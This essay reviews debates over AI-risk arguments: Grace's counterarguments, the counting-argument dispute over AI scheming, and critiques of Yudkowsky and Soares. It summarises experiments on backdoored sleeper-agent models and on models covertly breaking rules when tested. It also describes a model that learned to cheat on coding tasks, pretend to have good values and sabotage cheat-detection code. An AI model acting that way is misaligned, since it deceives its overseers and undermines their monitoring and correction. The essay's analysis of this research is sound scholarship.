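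Nate Soares made a similar point on Twitter, joking that someone should wake him when the most facelike image an AI could produce looked human. A LessWrong commenter replied that the most typical image from a face generator is a normal face. Others said this was the wrong test, because an AI pursuing a goal looks for the highest-scoring example, not the most typical one. Another commenter doubted that agents work like that, since people don't choose friends by looking for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of friendliness. The thread did not settle whether agents work this way, and much of the case for the second step depends on it.

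Grace's strongest objection to the third step was that humans are powerful because they share and accumulate knowledge and cooperate well, not because each of them is clever. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. An AI slightly smarter than any person therefore shouldn't be able to match something like the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years. It would probably sell its work like everyone else, and its owners would keep the money. But Grace thought AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so the objection is mainly a reason to expect a slower loss of control.

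Jenner and Treutlein replied that people would keep building more capable AI systems until one could overpower humanity, rather than defending the claim that slightly superhuman AI could do so. This revised argument is reasonable, but it needs the extra assumption that our ability to control AI won't keep up. One commenter challenged this assumption by pointing out that modern weapons have made individual soldiers vastly more powerful, yet no soldier can take over a country alone, and coups often fail because the plotters can't coordinate. The commenter suggested that AI systems might keep each other in check in the same way. One of the reply's two writers agreed that they hadn't addressed this well, but argued that people might still gradually lose control of an economy they owned on paper.

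Jenner and Treutlein answered Grace's other objections more briefly, and some not at all. A second LessWrong reply, organised around the points on which its writer might change their mind, covered several of these.

| Grace's objection | What the replies did with it |
|---|---|
| AI may only care about the near future | Answered: taking over might help with goals only a few years away |
| Many tasks leave little room to outperform people | Answered: a few important tasks with plenty of room are enough |
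| Taking over the world is too costly to be worth it for most goals | Jenner and Treutlein left it alone; the second reply said one ambitious AI would be enough |
| People won't give important work to AI they can't trust | Jenner and Treutlein left it alone; the second reply thought excluding AI would need harsh worldwide rules |
| People with AI tools may nearly keep up with independent AI | Jenner and Treutlein left it alone; the second reply said people think too slowly |
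| The same argument would prove that corporations will destroy us | Answered: a corporation has relatively few people, who only partly share each other's values and find it costly to coordinate |

The answer about corporations is partly a concession to Grace. She had written that if corporations are safe for reasons like these, the argument about AI should include those reasons, and the original outline didn't. Another commenter accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that corporations are building the dangerous AI, so someone who warned against them 500 years ago would have been right.

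### How the essay was received

LessWrong readers gave Grace's essay a score of 371 and wrote more than 120 comments. A moderator promoted it to the site's curated list despite disagreeing with most of its arguments. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed it twelfth in the early voting on the best posts of 2022, a year in which the site published 5,330 posts (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*). One reader who returned to the essay said it was still one of the clearest resources on the case against AI risk and that they had often sent people to it.

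This engagement included real concessions. But MIRI, whose arguments Grace was mostly questioning, contributed very little. Soares praised Grace for saying something potentially unpopular, then apologised for being too busy to write more than a tweet.

Readers also had reason to see Grace as an ally. In December 2022 AI Impacts published Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", which ranked three places above the counterarguments in the same vote. Someone who made the same sixteen points but concluded that AI was safe might have been received less warmly.

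Three years after Grace's outline, Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize still couldn't find an agreed statement of the case, so hers had evidently not become one.

The second LessWrong reply traced many of the gaps Grace identified to a single disagreement, over whether AI would improve itself explosively. Its writer granted that a slower takeoff seemed less likely to end in catastrophe. If Steven Byrnes is right, most of the field no longer expected a sudden takeoff by 2025. By the reply writer's reasoning, the field should then have been more worried by Grace's objections than it was in 2022.

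## The 2024 dispute over counting arguments for AI scheming

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the counting argument, one of the main reasons people give for expecting AIs to scheme. Both were machine learning researchers who wrote for a blog called AI Optimists. Two of the people best known for explaining the argument replied publicly within days. The exchange is a good test of how the community handles technical criticism, because anyone can compare the replies with the original criticism.

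### Two versions of the argument

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, set out the counting argument in a 2023 report called *Scheming AIs*. Suppose training has produced an AI that earns a lot of reward. If it does so honestly, it must have a fairly specific goal, such as doing what its users ask, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now will help it achieve that goal later. There are therefore many more possible schemers than honest AIs. The strict version of the argument concludes that, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

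Carlsmith explained this version but preferred a "hazy" one. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admitted that this argument was "not especially principled". He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for AIs that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

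### Why networks don't just memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, showed that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion everyone knows is false, that nearly every neural network should overfit, meaning that it memorises its training examples and gives nonsense answers to everything else. A network learns by adjusting its parameters, a huge set of internal numbers, until its answers match the training examples. It could do this by finding the general rule or by memorising the examples. There are far more ways to give nonsense answers to everything else than to follow the rule, so a counting argument would favour overfitting.

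Their example was a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function here is a list of answers, one for each problem. There are 19,999^100,000,000 such lists, a number about 430 million digits long.

The network trained on 992 problems. That leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that get every training problem right, and only one of them adds correctly on all the other problems too. A function picked at random from this set would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, out of almost 100 million. The share of functions that get more than half right is so small that the software used to calculate it rounded it to zero. But real networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

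Bigger networks usually do better on new problems, although the counting argument also implies that they should do worse because they can represent more bad functions. Training can find these bad functions. Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks were quite close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right.

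This is a strong objection to the strict argument. Even if most of the options are bad, we can't infer that training will select a bad one until we know something about how it selects.

### Indifference and goals

Belrose and Pope blamed the mistake on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But it gives different answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. For example, if we treated every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely, we would expect dice to often land on a corner. We could also give anything a 50 percent chance by listing two outcomes, that it happens and that it doesn't.

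The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested keeping the principle but applying it only to the most fundamental factors, the ones that explain the rest. That might rescue the counting argument, because if an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could treat all goals as equally likely without treating all functions that way. Belrose and Pope therefore also argued that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. In their view, an AI learns many habits suited to particular situations, and its "goal" is just people's description of the resulting pattern of behaviour.

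They imagined a hospital system that asks a language model for a large number of plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expected the system to exploit quirks in the scoring, however many plans it considered. It might, for instance, tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The system would be useless, but it wouldn't be plotting against anyone.

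This part of the post is less convincing. Carlsmith pointed out that people buy flights to New York because they want to go there, so goals help explain what people do, and an AI that plans as people do would have goals in the same sense. Belrose later clarified that she and Pope didn't deny that some AIs would have goals, and that this part of their argument mattered only to readers who still accepted some form of the indifference principle.

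"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" also argued that evolution and AI training only need to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. One LessWrong reader found this claim remarkable, given that South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Evolution shaped people to have children in a world without modern contraception, and they had fewer once it became available.

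The authors concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AIs was perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thanked them and called the post valuable. He thought the theoretical arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention, and said it would be "super good news" if they were all bogus.

But he denied that the post had covered the main arguments. In his report, he had discussed two others that depend on the path training takes. In one, an AI picks up a goal early in training that happens to correlate with reward, and later becomes clever enough to see that behaving well will protect that goal. In the other, training pushes a capable AI towards the nearest goal that earns full reward, and the smallest change needed may be to turn it into a schemer. Carlsmith thought that both arguments made some use of the variety of possible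 scheming goals, but that neither simply restated the counting argument.

Carlsmith answered the comparison with memorising with an example about a man called Bob. All we know is that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant were equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food would be 1,000 in 1,101, or about 91 percent. Carlsmith claimed only that the chance should be "hefty". Then we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but Carlsmith didn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

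It would be different if we had seen Bob seek out Mexican food in another town. Similarly, Carlsmith said he would pay less attention to counting if someone showed that training tends to avoid schemers, and he urged the authors to concentrate on showing that. They had given a few brief reasons and promised a later post. One reason was that networks work like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. That argument looks weaker now that leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

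Carlsmith also asked how Belrose and Pope would reason about a murder in a town of 1,000 people if they had no clues. Most people would spread their suspicion widely, and Belrose and Pope hadn't explained why that was acceptable if the principle of indifference was always wrong.

The restaurant analogy makes the hazy counting argument look better than it is. A town probably has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because people there like Chinese food, so the number of restaurants is evidence about where Bob will eat. Nobody has a similar reason to think that the number of possible goals of some kind is evidence about how often training produces them.

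### Partial agreement

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, commented on the EA Forum copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He agreed that the strict argument was very weak and the hazy one weak, but thought the title and the 0.1 percent figure were overconfident. He wrote that a better argument was that the way companies train AIs might accidentally reward scheming. He still doubted that scheming would lead to human extinction, because people would spend more on preventing scheming if it turned out to be common.

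Belrose answered that she saw no need to address this possibility without a concrete proposal for how it might happen. She also called Barnett's complaint about the phrase "no evidence" an isolated demand for rigour, a standard people apply only to claims they dislike. Linch, a forum member, searched the site and found the phrase in only two post titles, this one and one of Pope's.

Ebenezer Dukakis wrote in a comment that October that researchers had spent years learning how to stop networks from overfitting. He thought they could probably learn to prevent scheming too, but the first networks large enough to scheme might do so by default, before anyone had learned how to prevent it. If he is right about the history, the comparison between scheming and memorising is less reassuring than it looks.

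On LessWrong, a commenter who had given feedback on a draft called the comparison with overfitting a straw man, arguing that proponents of counting arguments had never meant to count functions. The commenter was more sympathetic to the sections on goals and simplicity, and thought the published versions of the counting argument were too vague to support much.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was the most critical. He wrote in his EA Forum summary that the authors had made "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake" that ruined their whole argument. He thought they should have counted programs, because many different programs can compute the same function.

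Suppose, for example, that every program is 20 bits long, and we choose one by flipping a coin for each bit. A program that follows the general rule needs 5 bits of instructions, and the computer ignores the other 15. A program that memorises the training examples needs 15 bits to store them, and the last 5 determine its answers to all other inputs.

| | Different functions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
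| Follows the rule | 1 | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| Memorises the examples | 32 | 2^5 = 32 |

Memorising looks 32 times more likely than following the rule if we count functions, but following the rule is 1,024 times more likely if we count programs. Shorter programs have an advantage because they leave more bits free to take any value. The universal prior formalises this idea by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Hubinger argued that a proper counting argument therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so their success at addition is not evidence against counting arguments.

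He was right about this, but it doesn't show that schemers will outnumber honest AIs. In the same example, suppose an honest goal takes 5 bits to specify and each scheming goal takes 10. The honest goal has 32 times as many programs as any one scheming goal. Schemers would outnumber honest AIs only if there were more than 32 of these 10-bit scheming goals, or if some scheming goals were much shorter. Hubinger usually argued that the simplest scheming goal was simpler than the simplest honest one. Nobody has measured how simple either is for a real network.

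Belrose replied that giving more weight to short programs isn't indifference, since it builds in a strong assumption about what is likely. She also saw no reason to expect conclusions about idealised programs to apply to neural networks, which learn very differently. If the universal prior implied scheming, she took that as a sign that it was a bad model of real training. Hubinger agreed that the prior was wrong in many ways. He said he had used it only because it was the simplest way to expose the error, and that he would happily count over a network's actual parameters if researchers understood them well enough.

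### Where the real argument was

Alex Turner, who had read a draft of the post, asked how anyone was supposed to have known about Hubinger's version. He had spent years in the field and talked to dozens of people about the draft's ideas, and none of them had mentioned it.

Turner pointed to Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, in which Hubinger introduced simplicity by asking how many models there are of each kind. He compared a model with exactly our values to Christ and said there was essentially only one. This makes sense if he was counting functions or goals, but little sense if he was counting a network's parameter settings, because many different settings produce the same behaviour.

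Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea informally and had never believed in counting functions. The talk supports both men to some extent. When an audience member asked what he meant by "model space", Hubinger said he usually meant either the parameters or the functions. But he also described an experiment in which a network could sort objects by shape or by colour, and always learned to use colour. He said the outcome depended on which rule was simpler and easier for training to find, which is inconsistent with thinking all functions are equally likely.

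Turner thought the draft had been clearer than the published post, because it had traced the mistake to counting functions instead of parameter settings. He and Hubinger agreed on that point, but Belrose thought indifference was wrong in general, whatever people were counting. The published post therefore made a bolder claim than the one Turner could best defend.

### How the replies rate

Carlsmith's reply was the best. He conceded that his argument wasn't rigorous, said what evidence would make him drop it, and answered both the comparison with memorising and the attack on the principle of indifference. Barnett conceded even more, but this was easier for him because he already doubted that scheming would be catastrophic.

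Hubinger also conceded that some people did make the simpler argument that Belrose and Pope had attacked, and called it "a pretty fair objection" that he had never written up a careful version of his own. But he said he was too busy with experiments to write one, which left the critics with only fragments of his argument to respond to.

Belrose kept criticizing the universal prior as a model of neural networks, and he kept answering that he had used it only to find the error in her reasoning. He eventually told her he would stop responding because she was "just not reading anything" he wrote.

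Hubinger's tone was hostile at times. He wrote that the post read to him as though its authors hadn't understood the argument and had therefore concluded that it made no sense. He also claimed their reasoning didn't correspond to any well-defined mathematical object. Turner showed that it did, since the set of functions that fit the training data is well defined, and asked him to retract some of his criticism. Another commenter agreed with Turner. Hubinger offered to apologise if he had misinterpreted anyone, but maintained that counting functions was the wrong approach.

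The critics could be dismissive too. Belrose brushed aside Barnett's suggestion about training, the most promising alternative anyone raised. Readers gave Barnett's comment a score of 51 and Belrose's reply a score of 1.

By the definition used here, the community engaged with this critique. The two people whose arguments it attacked replied in detail and said what they accepted. The critique also stayed visible. Will Howard curated it on the EA Forum in October 2024 and wrote that it had been a turning point for him, after which he largely rejected counting arguments. Later posts linked to it, including Open Philanthropy's February 2025 list of technical research it wanted to fund. Carlsmith has since moved to Anthropic, where he works on the values of its model, Claude.

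### The argument returns

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book revived the dispute. According to its online resources, an AI might not pursue what people trained it to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". A reader pressed MIRI to respond to the objection to such counting arguments. A staff member replied, but stressed that the answer was personal and that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had commented on it.

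A reviewer of the LessWrong copy of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disliked much of the philosophy but thought the core point so underappreciated that the post deserved "a very grudging +9". The reviewer mentioned an AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than get the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, even though countless strange rules would still have fitted the examples.

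Steven Byrnes persuaded the reviewer to cut the score to +1. He argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, as in the example with 20-bit programs. He also explained why success at addition or video games may tell us little about scheming. Researchers can catch a network that has memorised its examples by testing it on new ones, but a schemer would get those right too, because doing so serves whatever goal it has.

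This is the best reply to the comparison with memorising, but it assumes an AI that already understands its situation and can deceive people. Byrnes accepted this, and agreed that counting arguments would be negligible evidence for doom unless there were other reasons to think that kind of scheming was a realistic possibility. He and the two critics therefore disagreed more about what powerful AIs will be like than about how to count.

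In May 2026 another LessWrong writer used Bertrand's paradox to argue against the principle of indifference. The paradox concerns a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on how the chord is chosen. The writer thought "a random AI goal" was just as ambiguous.

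One commenter answered that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Very few of the possible DNA strands that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, but evolution produced legs anyway. The writer still accepted that counting gives some evidence, and so did not go as far as Belrose and Pope.

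Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, went further and compared MIRI's reasoning to that of creationists, who calculate the odds against a protein forming by chance and ignore natural selection. Gyges quoted Yudkowsky's old remarks about the vast space of possible minds and a newer MIRI statement that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. These quotations suggest that some people did rely on the simple version of the argument. But the comparison with evolution doesn't show that training will produce what people want, because training favors whatever earns reward, just as natural selection favors whatever reproduces. Gyges accepted that AI could still be dangerous, and objected mainly to treating disaster as inevitable.

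### What experiments have found

Hubinger wanted to settle the matter with experiments. In *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study, he and his colleagues had trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially in large models. He told Belrose that this disproved the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning. Turner objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the models, so the study showed very little about whether it would arise by itself. Hubinger granted that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the study the best evidence available.

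Later experiments addressed the question more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AIs for scheming, reported that leading models sometimes hid information or secretly broke rules in tests. Extra training cut the rate of these covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also became more likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

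That November, Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger, described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They had told it about ways to cheat and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model also began doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as pretending to have good values and trying to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely kept the cheating from leading to this other misbehavior.

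These results make 0.1 percent look much too low, at least if we use "scheming" loosely. Carlsmith used the word only for AIs that behave well in training to serve a longer-term goal, and it is hard to show that a model has one. But the results don't show that the counting argument was sound, so Belrose and Pope may have been right to reject it even though they underestimated the risk. The Anthropic model went wrong because its training rewarded cheating, which is close to the possibility Barnett had raised and Belrose had set aside.

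None of this affects how well people treated the critics, because Carlsmith and Hubinger replied in early 2024, before these experiments. How carefully they answered doesn't depend on whether the critics were right. If the experiments had found no deception, Hubinger's point about programs would still have been correct, and his tone would have been just as sharp.

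## Other optimist critiques from 2023 to 2026

Pope had been criticising Yudkowsky's arguments for almost a year before he and Belrose challenged the counting argument. In March 2023 he published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which went through a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had predicted disaster. Pope argued that Yudkowsky greatly overstated how hard it would be to align AI, that human values were not so complex, and that current training methods could instil them.

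### Evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky often compares AI training to human evolution, which selected for having many descendants but produced people who invented contraception. He concludes that an AI trained to behave well may not want to, and that this will show once it is powerful. A related argument is that there will be a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour doesn't, much as human abilities suddenly outgrew those of other animals.

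Pope answered the second argument in a separate essay. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but almost all of that is lost when it dies, and evolution changes the genes only slightly from one generation to the next. In Pope's account, human abilities shot up when culture let people pass on what they had learned. But AI training doesn't lose its progress in this way, so he saw no reason to expect a similar leap. He concluded that evolution was no evidence about how fast AI would develop.

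*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* called this "quite a leap". Explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence for anything, and most other comparisons with the past would fail the same test. Another researcher replied because the essay had won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest and he didn't want such a visible essay to mislead people about evolutionary history. If Pope's explanation is correct, it weakens the case for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It has less bearing on the contraception argument, which is about what an AI wants rather than how fast it improves.

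Yudkowsky mostly left others to answer the March post. The LessWrong user Vaniver replied at length, and Yudkowsky spoke well of those replies. A commenter later suggested that Pope's writing took so much effort to understand that anyone with many people to talk to would give him low priority. But the commenter also thought Yudkowsky gave up too easily when Pope's wording was imprecise, and stressed that this had little to do with whether Pope was right.

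### Which comes first, obedience or scheming?

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), Wheaton made a narrower argument. To become a schemer, an AI must care about something beyond its current task, understand that training could change its goals, and decide to behave well for now to protect those goals. Wheaton argued that an AI that has learned from human writing will understand what people are asking for before it meets any of these conditions, and that further training can then make it care about following directions, leaving it with no other goal to hide.

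Wheaton deliberately left out AIs that pursue reward for its own sake, which he considered a much more plausible danger. The figure in his title is therefore his estimate for only one route to disaster.

Wheaton thanked Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, for comments that helped him clarify the argument. He made significant changes before entering it in the same contest as Pope's essay, but kept the original post online because the discussion under it was important. When a reader pointed out that he was using "deception" for something more specific, he changed the term.

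People still disagreed widely about the answer. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, an imaginary sceptic puts the probability between 0.1 and 1 percent, and an imaginary advocate puts it at 40 percent. The advocate begins by comparing AI to job applicants and politicians, who often hide their real motives from the people choosing them. The comparison works if the AI already has its own motives when the selection starts, as a job applicant does, but Wheaton's central argument is that it won't.

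### "AI is easy to control"

At the end of November 2023, Pope and Belrose launched the AI Optimists website with an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argued that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over another person. Developers can directly adjust every number in the network to make good behaviour more likely, decide what the AI sees, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Each controllable generation of AI could help control the next, even at superhuman levels.

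Byrnes (2023) replied on 1 December in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. He was much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose but welcomed their essay as substantive. His first objection was that an easy method of control is no help if people don't use it. He argued that someone will want an AI determined to win a war or make a fortune, or will think it cruel to build AIs with no aims of their own, or will just be curious. Byrnes accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether society would survive such AIs, but he didn't think anyone could consider the question carefully and put the risk at 1 percent.

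Byrnes's other main objection was that the essay relied on features of the language models of the time. He expects future AI to work more like a brain and to keep learning while people use it. Developers could test such a system thoroughly, but reading even one newspaper afterward would make it slightly different from the system they had tested.

Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. She suggested letting the AI keep learning during the tests and seeing what happened. Another reader remarked that people's habits and values mostly stay the same after they read the morning news. Byrnes agreed that one newspaper would probably be harmless, but thought a better comparison was a startup founder who spends years learning new things on the job. He also warned against deciding that language models are safe, then adding a lot of open-ended trial-and-error learning and assuming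 that the old reasons for confidence still hold. His warning has become more relevant, because companies have since trained their models much more heavily to act as agents.

Two safety researchers raised further problems in the comments. Sam Marks agreed with Pope and Belrose that developers have big advantages and that evolution is a misleading comparison in many respects. But he worried about the difference between what pleases the people who rate an AI's answers and what they really want. If the AI knows that a thumbs-up button determines its reward, and users have always pressed it when they were happy, it might learn to value either the button press or the users' happiness, because both would have earned the same reward in training.

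Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim that each generation of AI could control the next. He thought this would work if each generation could make sure its successor was properly aligned, but might not if people only monitored each generation closely enough to prevent a catastrophe. Every AI smarter than its makers could then be a schemer, waiting for a task that no human could check. Small risks would also add up. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is only about 60 percent.

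Pope and Belrose had promised a longer answer to the pessimists. Marks asked them to include a better argument on this point than the claim that fixing problems as they arise should work. Their post on counting arguments, published in February, addressed a different question.

Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res, also replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2 December 2023). He said he had only skimmed the essay and was "unimpressed". He thought that by the time researchers understood a network well enough to align it, they would already have learned how to make it far more capable. He also said the essay confused an AI that knows what people want with one that cares about it.

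The respondent, evidently Pope, said Soares had misread both points. The essay's claim about adjusting networks didn't require anyone to understand them, because training changes behaviour even if developers don't know how the network works. Its claim about values was that an AI can easily adopt human values as its own, not just know them. The respondent asked Soares to read the essay properly or not respond at all.

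That complaint was fair, but Soares's post made one argument that held despite the misreading. He wrote that if someone bred squirrels to reproduce, their failure to invent birth control would not be substantial evidence about what they would do if they were much smarter. EA Forum readers gave Soares a score of minus 17, so they didn't automatically reward the more pessimistic side. On LessWrong, a reader of the quick takes asked for a proper dialogue between Soares and Belrose, because hundreds of people were making career decisions that depended on who was right.

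### Turner's memo

Alex Turner wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) for a retreat, after reading a draft of the post on counting arguments. He argued that several well-known reasons for expecting alignment to fail were unsound, so people who had become more worried because of them should become less worried again. He made clear that he wasn't claiming alignment would be easy.

His main new example was about reward. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* says that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that tries to maximise its reward, and that a clever enough system will therefore seize control of the reward signal. Turner called this "nonsense". In the simplest version of the method, each update works roughly like this:

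change to the network = learning rate × reward × the change that would make the action more likely

If an AI writes one answer that earns a reward of 2 and another that earns 1, training makes both more likely but pushes about twice as hard on the first. The reward sets the size of the push, and nothing in the training formula makes the AI want reward. Turner thought he had wasted thousands of hours of research because he had missed this.

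Several readers thought Turner had been unfair to Bostrom. One pointed out that Bostrom's book discussed other kinds of reinforcement learning. Another cited AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. Given enough search, it will choose whatever leads to the highest reward, even if that means giving up pieces it usually tries to keep. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from what the network has learned, not from the search. Since 2016, a third reader had heard people in the field explain reward much as Turner did. This reader thought they had instead wrongly assumed that a system trained to get a high reward would behave like one that gets the highest possible reward.

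One commenter called the memo the best statement on LessWrong of its core point about scheming. Another accepted the point but put the risk nearer 5 percent than 0.1 percent. When asked about AIs that companies train by trial and error for a very long time, until they can pursue goals in all kinds of situations, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would necessarily end in disaster. He had already excluded from his argument systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. Leading companies now train their models this way, so the memo is less reassuring about today's AI than it was about the models of early 2024.

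Turner also worried about politics, because activists, lobbyists and researchers were asking Washington for sweeping new laws and he thought some of the requests rested on bad arguments. He quoted members of Congress who had complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and hadn't faced enough expert criticism. He still thought it reasonable to plan specific countermeasures in case an AI was caught seeking power, as long as lawmakers didn't treat that as the probable outcome.

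The worry is reasonable, but a law can still be good even if someone defends it with a bad argument. Turner himself feared that governments would misuse AI, that competition would push companies to let it make important decisions, and that a few people would end up with too much power. Those fears might also justify regulation, though probably not the same rules. He left LessWrong that November but continued to work on alignment.

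### The critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book gave optimists a single text to criticize. In November of that year, Barnett and his two Mechanize co-founders called it the nearest thing to a standard case for doom, but said it offered almost no evidence. The book's online appendix does list cases of AIs behaving badly, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, and presents them as signs of "alien drives". The founders replied that these are all very human things to do.

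Barnett and colleagues' most interesting charge was that nothing could count against the book's theory. The book argues that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because companies train it to seem friendly. The critics compared this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with such a plot, but nobody would believe in it without a specific reason.

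This is the same dispute as the one over Soares's squirrels. A theory can reasonably predict that trouble will come only later. But if a blackmailing AI makes the theory more likely, an AI that had the chance to blackmail someone and didn't must make it at least slightly less likely. The book's defenders can accept that and still think the effect is small, since today's AIs have little chance of taking over.

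The founders also returned to evolution, arguing that training is more like how a person learns, because evolution can only change an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts the whole network that produces an AI's behaviour. They thought that someone who grows up where everyone considers it wrong to charge interest will probably think so too. An EA Forum commenter answered that genes also specify how a brain learns, and that developers don't choose each adjustment to a network but pick a fairly simple measure of success, apply a standard rule to everything, and see what works. That reply is persuasive about how much control developers have in practice, though it doesn't show that the two processes are alike in other ways.

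Christiano had suggested a third comparison, selective breeding, in his 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought that people who carefully bred animals, or even humans, to be friendly and obedient would probably succeed within the normal range of human behaviour, and that the method might break down only far beyond it. One critic of the book complained that it devoted a whole chapter to denying this sort of claim, and that MIRI had still not answered his point about breeding.

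Barnett and colleagues used Microsoft as a counterexample to the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it couldn't take over the world either. They expected AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people could find and fix problems. A commenter objected that early humans passed through such a stage too, and then became powerful enough to wreak havoc worldwide.

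A member who liked the essay cross-posted it to the EA Forum, where other members did much of the arguing for and against it. One thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. This member also wished the founders had answered the best version of the argument and not just the book's. Another replied that if readers improve an argument too much, it is no longer the one its authors made. The member who posted the essay offered to bet against people who expected powerful AI soon. Money would be useless to a worried person after a catastrophe, so the two sides discussed paying that person $1,000 immediately. If nothing had happened by the end of 2034, the person would pay back $2,000 plus the growth of the stock market.

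Like Clara Collier, Will MacAskill complained that the book's argument had changed too little after a decade of progress in AI. The book's answer is its argument about friendliness, that language models learned to imitate people and so reveal little about what a more powerful system would want. That explains why the argument changed so little, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the behaviour of real AIs should count for more than theory.

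The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog got a warmer reply. The blogger estimated a one-in-fifty chance that AI would kill everyone or permanently take control, and disliked that the book used parables where it needed arguments, but still encouraged readers to look for jobs in alignment. One of the book's defenders praised this "sobriety and integrity" before disputing much of the review. The defender denied that the book was trying to make readers more than 90 percent sure of the claim in its title. A commenter replied that, in that case, the book's authors had mostly not explained why they were so sure themselves.

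Tone seems to have depended more on the people involved than on the year. Byrnes was courteous and Soares was dismissive within two days of each other in 2023, and the defender who answered Bentham's Bulldog was friendly. But the Mechanize essay was angrier than most of the earlier ones and compared the book's methods to theology. One EA Forum commenter found such pieces "very angsty" and sensed bad blood, but had also seen LessWrong attacks on the Mechanize group that seemed excessive. Another blamed Yudkowsky's habit of insulting people, citing a remark that those who expect human-level AI to take more than 30 years are no smarter than a potted plant.

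### When a conflict of interest matters

The commenter who sensed bad blood suspected the Mechanize founders of holding a grudge, not of protecting their profits. But one could easily object on financial grounds too, since the founders run an AI company that would probably suffer if governments took the book's advice and stopped AI development. Their essay opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

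A conflict of interest is a good reason to discount someone's word. Suppose an independent inspector would approve 95 percent of safe machines and 20 percent of unsafe ones. If you began with even odds that a machine was safe, the inspector's approval should make you about 83 percent sure. A salesman might approve 95 percent of safe machines and 80 percent of unsafe ones, so his approval should make you only about 54 percent sure.

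Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in their conclusions, but readers can check for themselves whether evolution acts only on genes or whether Microsoft is a good comparison. That interest matters more when Barnett and colleagues say that harmful behaviour in AIs is rare, because readers have to trust them not to have overlooked inconvenient cases. It would also be a good reason to give less weight to a risk estimate offered without an argument.

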